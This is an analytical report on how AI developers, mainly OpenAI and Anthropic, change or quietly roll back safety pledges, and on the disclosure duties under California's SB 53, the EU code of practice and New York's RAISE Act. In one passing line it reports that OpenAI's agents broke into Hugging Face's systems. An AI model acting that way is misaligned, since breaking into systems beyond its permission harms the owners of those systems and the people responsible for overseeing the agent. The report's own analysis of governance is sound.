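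When Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced the deal, he predicted that "safety will be prioritized". Ebrahim found no indication of whether Bonta knew that the mission statement had changed. Bonta could not have learned of it from the tax return, which Altman signed almost three weeks after the announcement, but the shorter sentence had been on OpenAI's website for years.

### Whether OpenAI told anyone

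The change was a silent edit. OpenAI disclosed the new wording, as required, but doesn't appear to have told anyone that it was new. It could have noted the change in one sentence in the return's schedule for explanations, where it explained its change of name.

If the omission was a clerical accident, OpenAI's directors probably could have caught it. According to the return, an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors reviewed and approved it, and every director received a copy before OpenAI filed it. The directors may not have compared the mission statement with the previous year's.

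The change to the mission statement was mild for a silent edit. The replacement sentence was already familiar, and the old statement is permanently available to the public. "Safely benefits humanity" did not commit OpenAI to any particular test or safeguard, so it is hard to name an action that the old mission ruled out and the new one allows. By contrast, when OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses, it removed a specific rule that customers had to follow.

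### What the returns reveal about conduct

The first return without "safely" in the mission statement also lists the charity's 22 grants for 2024, which totaled $7,610,333. Fourteen of them, worth $4,927,000, were for "superalignment" research. Another $1,000,000 went to an AI safety fund and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Safety work therefore received $6,260,333, or about 82% of the grant money.

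The grants don't fit well with a charity abandoning safety, but they are tiny beside OpenAI's spending on its models. OpenAI also disbanded its own superalignment team in May of that year. The grants show what the charity funded, not how carefully the company tested ChatGPT.

The charity had become a very small part of OpenAI by then. WTOP News reported that the charity's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up the for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 the charity had one employee and received $4,433 in contributions. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the outlet that the tax forms were poorly suited to showing what OpenAI does or how far that serves its charitable mission. He said people tend to focus on the money, but an equally important question is whether the product serves humanity as OpenAI envisioned. Answering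 that would take evidence about the company's testing, its safeguards and the decisions of its safety committee, which a change to one line of a tax return doesn't provide.

The foundation is still a charity and has filed a return for 2025, although Gioino described the 2024 return as the last in which OpenAI would claim tax-exempt status. In the new return, the foundation valued its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A year earlier it had held about $14 million. The coverage did not give the new return's mission statement. The foundation probably still uses the short version, since a spokesperson had described the mission as ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity, according to a Chinese account of the filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

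## Openly announced rollbacks in 2026, compared with silent ones

OpenAI changed its mission statement in a tax return that few people read. Three months later, Anthropic withdrew a far more important promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026. It published the new policy and a blog post about it on the same day, and gave TIME an interview about the change. But the announcement left out several substantive changes, so this rollback was also partly silent.

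### What Anthropic had promised

Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's old policy with the new one in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They quote Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If a model became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready, the old policy required Anthropic to stop developing and deploying it until they were.

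Anthropic's original 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. An ordinary competitor could now trigger it, although Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle.

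Anthropic left the wider exception out of the eleven changelog entries it wrote for that version, which took effect in October 2024. Its first large step away from a firm pause was therefore missing from the changelog, and it announced the next one sixteen months later. Many people kept treating the pause as binding, and according to Williams and Freund, the company did not correct them.

### What replaced the pause

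Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that one company can't keep the overall risk low alone. If a careful developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also described its old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description overlooks the exception and makes the old promise sound firmer than it was.

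The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to resist theft by state-backed attackers, which Anthropic will work towards but won't promise to achieve alone. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

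Anthropic also committed to publishing two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public safety goals that are "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must cover the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify them. If the case for going ahead relies largely on the argument that rivals create much of the same risk anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

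Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix. These circumstances involve "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
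| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has such a model and weak precautions | No |
| Anthropic can't tell how good its competitors' precautions are | Apparently not, though it promises to use its best judgement |
| A competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |

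Suppose Anthropic and one careless rival both have such a model, and Anthropic's safeguards fall short. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop unless the rival's behaviour amounted to an extreme emergency. Under the 2024 policy, it could have lowered its standards while lobbying the US government. Under version 3.0, it can continue if it explains why in a Risk Report and describes what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the change, and it is a likely one in a crowded industry.

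Williams and Freund also question whether Anthropic, with the general promise gone, would pause even if it failed to keep the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally.

### What the announcement left out

In its two-sentence changelog entry for version 3.0, Anthropic calls the version "a comprehensive rewrite" and directs readers to the blog post for a summary of the changes. The entry doesn't list the changes, though Anthropic promises in the same document to record the differences from the previous version in the changelog.

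In that post, Anthropic (2026) was frank about what had gone wrong. It had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had been slow to act. The company also disclosed, as few companies do, a quieter option it had turned down. It could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

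However, the post does not contain the word "pause". Anthropic wrote of adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". A reader could tell from this that the company was promising less, but not that it had dropped its promise to stop. The introduction to the policy itself is clearer. The table compares the two texts on five of the changes Williams and Freund identify.

| Change in version 3.0 | Blog post | Policy text |
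|---|---|---|
| No general promise to stop if safeguards fall short | In general terms only | Reasons given in the introduction |
| Security against state-backed theft becomes a recommendation | In general terms only | Set out in the table of recommendations |
| The lower of two thresholds for automating AI research disappears | No mention | No explanation |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons disappear from the risks covered | No mention | No explanation |
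| References to cyber operations disappear | No mention | No explanation |

The most serious omission is the old policy's lower research threshold. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The new policy keeps only the much higher threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress, so a model between the two no longer triggers this requirement. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that adding earlier thresholds might be sensible, but did not mention that it had removed one.

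It had also been getting close to that threshold. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its version-history page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The practical loss may be small, because the company published a report on the model's potential for sabotage the same day, and its new Risk Reports must cover the same danger. But someone who read only the announcement would not have known the threshold was gone.

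Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have dropped radiological and nuclear risks because it no longer thought they were likely to cause a catastrophe. That would be a respectable reason, and Anthropic could have stated it in one sentence. The change on cyber operations is smaller because the old policy listed them only as under "active assessment".

The omission still looks odd in hindsight. Six weeks later, Anthropic published research on the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic acted cautiously and restricted the model's release, even though it had just dropped this danger from its policy.

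### The versions that followed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, making five versions in 134 days. It described these smaller revisions in more detail than the version 3.0 rewrite. Its version-history page linked marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0. A comparison for 3.0 would have shown the deleted risk categories, though it would have been of limited use for a complete rewrite.

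In version 3.1, effective 2 April, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. It said, correctly, that this had already been true under version 3.0, since a company can pause whether or not its policy says so. By version 3.4, Anthropic had reworded this as a promise to "strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer, which commits it only to considering a pause.

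Anthropic's two accounts of version 3.1 differ slightly. On the web page, it described two minor updates and said neither significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog, it listed three updates, including one about how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, and acknowledged that the new wording of the research threshold involved "some substantive changes". The shorter account is again more reassuring, though nobody was badly misled.

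The entry for version 3.4 is much better. It lists five changes, including at least one that critics could easily attack. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and it now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. The old promise mattered because Anthropic had cited those employees as a check on excessive redaction. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. The same version added a requirement that Anthropic disclose when it redacts something.

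Anthropic also explained how it would interpret the research threshold in an awkward case, so even readers who disagree with the interpretation know about it. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress while other obstacles halved it, the overall pace would be unchanged (2 × 0.5 = 1), and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

### What lies behind "quietly backed away"

The leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols", according to the description of Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which cited a new third-party review. The review was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's Index, because the institute published it in July 2026 and the story appeared on 7 July.

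Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Index, using evidence collected up to 3 June. One of the main findings is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. The finding doesn't include a claim that they did so quietly, which would be wrong for at least two of the four companies.

| Company | Reviewers' finding | How the company disclosed it |
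|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaced a unilateral pause with one that depends on competitors | Announced in February 2026, with other changes left out |
| OpenAI | Left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors | Announced in April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | "Effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework | Not covered in the finding; the current version dates from 17 April 2026 |
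| Meta | Backslid on its pause commitments | Not covered in the finding; it issued a renamed framework on 7 April 2026 |

Google DeepMind and Meta both published their new frameworks. The Index's reviewers assessed how strong the commitments were, so their findings don't show whether the companies told readers that they had weakened the promise to pause.

One reviewer also described Anthropic's new position slightly inaccurately, as "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors. The appendix firmly promises to delay in two situations, and "consider" applies only to the rest. The policy changes every few weeks, and the Index cites version 3.2, which Anthropic had replaced eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

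In 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its panel was independent, but the Index is still likely to treat the loss of a pause pledge as serious. The Index also notes that in June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, on condition that well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time. Neither company promised to slow or pause first, which for Anthropic was consistent with what it had written in February.

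### OpenAI's promised rewrite

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the new version or how it marks the changes. The new version can be compared with the one dated 15 April 2025, which the Future of Life Institute still listed as current in June 2026.

OpenAI announced a rewrite in advance, which gave outsiders time to save the old text. Advance notice doesn't reveal what will change, though. OpenAI also announced its April 2025 revision, but Steven Adler pointed out that its list of changes omitted the removal of a requirement to test fine-tuned models.

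Two provisions that the Index's reviewers criticised will be worth checking in the new version. One lets OpenAI relax its requirements in response to competitors, and the other lets its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. A rewrite that follows a security failure may well be stricter, and OpenAI would then have good reason to list the changes.

### Whether silence itself is a wrong

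Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, argues that people should judge a revision on its merits. He objects to the presumption that loosening a commitment is dishonourable, because it makes companies afraid to admit mistakes and slow to fix policies that aren't working. A promise made years in advance can also tie a company to the wrong precautions. He still wants revisions to face scrutiny and some friction, and says he spent about a year pushing for version 3.0.

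The old policy supports part of his case. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund accept this argument. They also think that openly dropping the commitment to pause was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't honour, or invoking the exception when the time came.

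Karnofsky's argument is a good defence of announced rollbacks but doesn't defend silent ones, because his standard works only for changes that people can see. Nobody can weigh the merits of removing nuclear risks from a policy without knowing that the company removed them, and people can still only guess at Anthropic's reasons.

Silent edits also reduce the value of pledges that nobody has touched. If a company always announces its changes, a reader who has heard nothing can assume that a pledge still stands. If it sometimes doesn't, hearing nothing is weaker evidence. Let $d$ be the chance that a company drops a given pledge within a year, and $a$ the chance that it announces the change if it does. After a year without an announcement, the chance that the pledge has gone is

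$$\frac{d(1-a)}{1-da}$$

Suppose a hypothetical company has a 20% chance of dropping its pledge over a year, and the year passes without an announcement. If the company always announces such changes, the chance that the pledge is gone is zero. If it announces half of them, the chance is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%. If it announces none, the chance is still 20%, so the reader has learned nothing from the silence. The only way to detect a silent removal is to keep checking the page, which the court in *Douglas* thought unreasonable to expect of a telephone customer.

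The argument that rewording a page harms nobody if the company behaves as before is fair for Anthropic's removal of the White House commitments, where no change in conduct has come to light. It is less convincing for promises about internal testing or security, because outsiders can rarely observe either. They have little to go on besides the published text, and a company that changes it silently takes away their best reason to start asking questions.

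Competitors also need to know when a safety pledge changes, and unannounced edits can do more damage as companies make their own restraint more dependent on their rivals'. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to match its rivals' precautions if it has strong evidence that those precautions are good. If a rival silently weakened its framework, Anthropic could be left relying on a promise that no longer existed.

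Developers don't need to announce every edit, and notices about trivial changes such as typo fixes would make the important ones harder to find. But announcing a substantive change takes very little effort. When Williams and Freund added information to their own article in March 2026, for example, they marked it with one dated sentence at the end.

### The incentive to stay quiet

Critics are sure to read about a rollback that a company announces, but the company may escape criticism altogether if it says nothing. Let $A$ be the harm from announcing, in lost trust and bad publicity, $S$ the harm from being caught after staying silent, and $p$ the chance of being caught. A company that cared only about its reputation would stay silent whenever $pS < A$. If being caught does twice as much harm as announcing, the company would stay silent whenever the chance of being caught is below one half.

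Announcing its rollback brought Anthropic criticism. One of the Index's reviewers wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the first recommendation to the company is to reverse it. Williams and Freund reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

Anthropic still received a B− for its safety framework, the highest grade of the nine companies, despite openly announcing its rollback. The open announcement also gave it the chance to persuade Williams and Freund, who began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive after studying it, largely because of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports.

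Critics could make that chance matter more by criticising the silence separately from the rollback. Judging by their titles, none of the Index's 37 indicators covers whether a company tells people when it changes a pledge. A developer that announces a rollback could therefore receive the same grade as one that hides the same rollback, unless a reviewer happened to consider the difference.

The strength of this incentive is still a guess. Anthropic's rollback drew more criticism than most silent edits, but it also removed a more famous promise, so the difference can't be attributed to the announcement alone. The chance of detection is even harder to estimate. Outsiders noticed within two days that OpenAI had deleted its military ban, but took seven months to notice that Anthropic had loosened its promise to define ASL-4, and other edits may never have been noticed. A better estimate would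 need a complete archive of every developer's policies over several years, with each substantive change checked against what the company announced at the time.

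## Version histories, changelogs and the legal duty to publish changes

Outsiders would not have to archive AI developers' policies if the developers kept complete archives themselves. Some developers keep partial archives. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish certain policy changes and the reasons for them.

### What a sound record contains

A reader should be able to reconstruct a change without relying on the company's description of it. That takes:

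- a version number, so that everyone knows which text they are arguing about
- the date the company published the new text and the date it took effect
- the full text of every earlier version, each at a web address that stays the same
- a complete diff between each version and the one before
- a reason for each substantive change
- the name of the person or body that approved it

For the invented pledge page used earlier to explain diffs, an entry could look like this:

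| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.1, replacing 1.0 |
| Dates | Published 17 March, in force 1 April |
| Earlier text | Link to version 1.0 |
| Changes | "every major model" becomes "major models"; sentence on outside experts deleted; newsletter line added; full diff linked |
| Reason | "Outside experts could not review every update in time" |
| Approved by | Board of directors, 10 March |

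An entry like this lets critics examine the company's stated reason for the change. That reason might justify using outside experts for fewer models, but it doesn't explain why the company completely dropped its promise to use them.

Readers can also use the diff to check the company's own list of changes, since past lists have left out substantive changes. When a company rewrites the whole document, a diff marks nearly every line, so the company could instead list each old commitment beside its replacement or mark it "dropped".

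### Safety frameworks

METR collected the update clauses of twelve frameworks in December 2025. Only Anthropic's included a promise to keep a changelog. The table gives the clauses of five developers, with Anthropic's taken from version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind and Meta have issued new frameworks since METR's review.

| Developer | Promised review | Who handles changes | When the public sees them | Changelog promised |
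|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed interval | Board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | By the date they take effect | Yes |
| OpenAI | At least yearly | Safety Advisory Group recommends | Not specified | No |
| Google DeepMind | At least yearly, sooner if the framework proves inadequate | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review | Not specified | No |
| Meta | Expects to update | Not specified | Not specified | No |
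| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Intends to publish updates, no date | No |

A developer can do more than its clause requires, as OpenAI did when it published an incomplete list of changes with its 2025 revision. But a company that never promised a changelog can leave one out without breaking a promise. Microsoft's clause is better than most on timing because the company promises to publish updates as it adopts them, though only "where appropriate".

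Anthropic keeps the fullest record of the five. A mid-2026 copy of its version-history page links every version back to 2023 and gives the date each took effect. The page lists marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two big rewrites. Version 2.1 was short enough for a comparison to be useful, and in it Anthropic recorded dropping its promise to define the next safety level in advance.

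The record also doesn't show who approved a particular change. The policy sets out the approval process, but the changelog entries don't give the date of the board's decision or any advice from the Trust.

Anthropic has loosened its rule on publishing changes. In version 2.2 it promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". In version 3.4 it promises to do so "prior to or on" the effective date. Anthropic can now publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which the old wording did not allow. The change is small but substantive, and no changelog entry mentions it.

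### Usage policies and general commitment pages

Usage policies tend to have dates because customers need to know which rules apply to them. Anthropic announced its August 2025 revision a month before it took effect and summarised the main changes in a post. OpenAI dates its policy and keeps a changelog, but the entries are brief. For example, OpenAI didn't mention in its entry on the January 2024 rewrite that it had deleted the ban on military use.

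Google keeps a good record of changes to its privacy policy by marking up old versions. Its rules on prohibited uses of generative AI, however, carry a last-modified date, from which readers can tell that something changed but not what. xAI also dates its acceptable use policy. Meta has issued a separate acceptable use policy with each generation of its open-weight Llama models, so the older rules remain available for comparison.

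Developers keep the weakest records of changes to their pages of general commitments. Google replaced its AI Principles on the same page in 2025, and the old list remained on Google's site mainly because the 2018 blog post stayed up. OpenAI has left its Charter and its post on the White House commitments in place, but these are dated documents rather than a maintained list with a version history. Neither Meta nor xAI appears to keep an archive of its general commitments.

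### What half-yearly archives miss

Anthropic keeps an archive of old copies on its transparency hub. As of July 2026, it has copies for January to June 2025, July to December 2025 and January to June 2026. The link to the last copy is also labelled July to December 2025, probably by mistake, so readers have to open both files to be sure that they differ.

Comparing these copies can reveal lasting changes. In the August 2025 copy, Anthropic listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the dangers for which its Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds. By July 2026, it listed only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not mention this change in its announcement of version 3.0.

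Temporary changes are much easier to miss. If a company saves a copy every $T$ days and removes a sentence for $t$ days, with $t$ less than $T$, the chance that one of the copies lacks the sentence is $t/T$, assuming the removal starts at a random time. For a two-week removal and copies 182 days apart, the chance is 14 ÷ 182, or about 8%.

Both 2025 copies in Anthropic's own archive list the White House commitments, so they don't show the removal that The Midas Project reported. The copies are also too far apart for readers to tell closely when an edit was made. Saving a copy after every edit would fix both problems, and it would take little extra work because Anthropic updates the page only occasionally.

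### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year.

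When a large developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification. It also doesn't require a version number, a diff or a copy of the old text, so a reader who didn't save the old text may be unable to check whether the justification covers every change.

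To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, a developer may redact what it publishes. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Separately, the law bans frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

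A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish a required document, making a banned statement or not following its own framework. Only California's attorney general can sue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although some of the duties apply to them.

The law covers a narrow range of pledges because of how the California Legislature defined catastrophic risk. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Pledges on bias or privacy almost always fall outside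 this definition. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so most of the disputed military work at Google and OpenAI would not count.

### Three invented edits under SB 53

Imagine that a large developer makes three edits on its website.

A company might delete the threshold in its framework that requires stronger safeguards for any model that could attack a power grid on its own. This is almost certainly a material modification, because it changes when the company has to act. The company must publish the new framework and its justification for the change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to restore the threshold, even if the justification is poor.

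During the 30 days, a company's published framework may differ from the one it applies. Suppose the company deletes the threshold internally on 1 June, releases a model on 10 June that would have crossed it, and publishes the new framework on 1 July. For the three weeks after the release, the published framework would still include a safeguard that the company no longer applies. The company could argue that it was following its framework as modified, and the attorney general could reply that the law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes.

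The company would still have to publish a transparency report if it released a new frontier model in the meantime. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. If the company implied in the report that it had followed the version on its website, it could violate the ban on misleading statements.

A developer might delete from its values page a promise that outside experts would test every major model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Although the promise concerned a catastrophic risk, deleting it would not trigger a duty to publish anything, because a values page is not normally part of the developer's framework. It could trigger one if the framework relied on that promise as a safeguard.

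SB 53 offers some protection while the sentence is still online. If the company had already stopped the tests, the sentence could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. As under federal deception law, the company could avoid this by deleting the sentence before stopping the tests.

**The company rewords a usage rule.** The old rule banned customers from using its models to break into computer systems, and the new one bans this only "without authorisation". The company doesn't have to announce the change at the time, but its transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model must include any restrictions that apply generally to the model's use. If the company reworded the rule on 10 April and released its next model on 1 September, it would have to include the new wording in that model's report, 144 days after the change, but wouldn't have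 to mark it as new. A watchdog could find the change by comparing that report with the previous one. As with the values page, the change could trigger the framework duty if the framework listed the old rule as a safeguard.

Only the deleted threshold clearly triggers a duty to tell the public that something changed. For the other two, whether the duty applies depends on what the company wrote in its own framework.

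### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the company was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

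Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company's voluntary policy is meant to reflect what it thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". In version 3.4 of that policy, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the document focused on its most important measures and not expand it to cover every legal obligation. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" differently from California's law, to mean dangers such as threats to human existence.

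This is a reasonable explanation for having two documents. A company that wants to change its voluntary policy every few weeks may not want each experiment to become a legal duty, and jurisdictions define risks differently. But it leaves open how much the company should promise in the binding document.

In her article for The Midas Project, Gallagher writes that Anthropic defines tiers of risk in the compliance framework without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without changing the document that the law covers. She argues that if the company with the strongest reputation for safety treats the law as an exercise in minimising its commitments, others will do the same.

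In the December post, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". It meant transparency practices such as publishing a framework, not the pause, but a reader could easily have taken this as reassurance about the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote 67 days later.

Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, SB 53 would have let the company drop its commitment to pause, because the law allows a company to withdraw a commitment if it publishes and justifies the change, as Anthropic did. Keeping the policy separate from the legal framework matters more for the changes Anthropic didn't explain, such as the removal of the lower threshold for automated research. If the policy had been the legal framework, the attorney general could have asked Anthropic for the missing justification.

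In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days later than its own policy required. If SB 53 had been in force and that policy had been the company's legal framework, the delay could have counted as a violation, though the penalty would probably have been small. Because the law can penalize developers for missing their own deadlines, every developer it covers has a reason to write fewer deadlines into the binding document, though Anthropic doesn't give this as its motive.

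Gallagher calls the compliance framework thinner in its commitments, but its scope is in some ways wider. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, all of which it removed from the list of risks in version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. Anthropic therefore still has to address these risks in its legal document.

The compliance framework needs a good version history too. In December 2025 Anthropic described it as covering cyberattacks, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 the description on the hub also included "harmful manipulation", with no date or reason given for the change. Anthropic may have expanded the framework to match the European Union's code, under which developers should assess that risk. If it did so after SB 53 took effect, the change was probably a material modification that required a published justification, even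 though it made the document stricter. Early readers found that Anthropic's online portal displayed the framework as page images with no download button, which makes it harder to compare versions.

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so Anthropic could be liable if it falsely claimed in its voluntary policy to have certain protections against biological misuse, even though that policy isn't its compliance framework. The attorney general could also argue that the voluntary policy is a "frontier AI framework" whatever Anthropic calls it, since the law defines the term as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic could respond that the law requires each developer to have "a" framework and that it has designated one. No court appears to have decided the question.

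Gallagher doubts that independent audits would fix this. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. She suggests a model from financial accounting, in which an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a government regulator oversees the nonprofit. She also cites the policy commentator Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of detailed standards may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write the best standards into law.

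Their disagreement is mainly about who should set safety standards. Legislators could require developers to keep old versions online and publish complete diffs without settling that disagreement, because such a rule would not depend on any view of the right threshold for a dangerous model.

### What the EU's code shows regulators and the public

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to Meta.

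The safety chapter is more specific than SB 53 about record-keeping. In passages that METR quotes, signatories promise to include with every update to their framework a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why" the framework changed. They must give the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, unredacted access to each update within five business days of confirming it.

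The public is entitled to much less. Signatories need to publish a summarised version of the framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks (roughly, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models). They may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The quoted passages do not require them to include the changelog in the public summary.

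| Part of the record | SB 53, for the public | EU code, for the AI Office | EU code, for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number and date | Not required | Required | Not specified |
| Old text | Not required | Already held from earlier submissions | Not required |
| Complete diff | Not required | Not required, but the changelog must describe how the text changed | Not required |
| Reasons | Required for material changes | Required for every update | Not specified |
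| Who approved the change | Not required | Not specified | Not specified |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days | Not specified |

Under the code, a developer that deleted a threshold would have to explain the change to the AI Office within about a week, but the public might see only a shorter summary without the threshold. In California, the public might have to wait a month but would then be entitled to an explanation. A developer subject to both could save effort by publishing its full EU changelog, except for passages it has good reason to withhold.

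### New York, Illinois and enforcement so far

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Legislators amended the act in early 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, so a material change to a framework should trigger much the same duty to publish and justify it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The act probably doesn't cover a values page outside the framework either.

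Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Its definitions and deadlines may differ from those of California and New York, so complying with one state's rules on changes may not satisfy another's.

California's attorney general doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 for an unpublished or unexplained change. The best-known accusation concerned OpenAI's conduct in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which The Midas Project alleged had violated the law. OpenAI denied this. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and it doesn't seem to have fined anyone over a missing changelog.

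Gallagher thinks California's penalty is too small to deter anyone. She notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annualised revenue in early 2026. At that rate, it would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Fines under the EU's AI Act for these developers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. But a lawsuit can bring bad publicity and force a company to hand over internal records, which may worry it more than the fine.

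The attorney general may need employees' help to discover a violation, because someone outside the company can't tell that it changed its framework without publishing the new version. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report on the employee disclosures the office has reviewed. The information will be anonymised and combined, so the public may learn that employees have reported violations without learning which companies were involved.

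Federal law could also override these state duties. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the recommendations didn't include a federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress followed them, Anthropic's only obligation to keep a changelog would again be its own promise.
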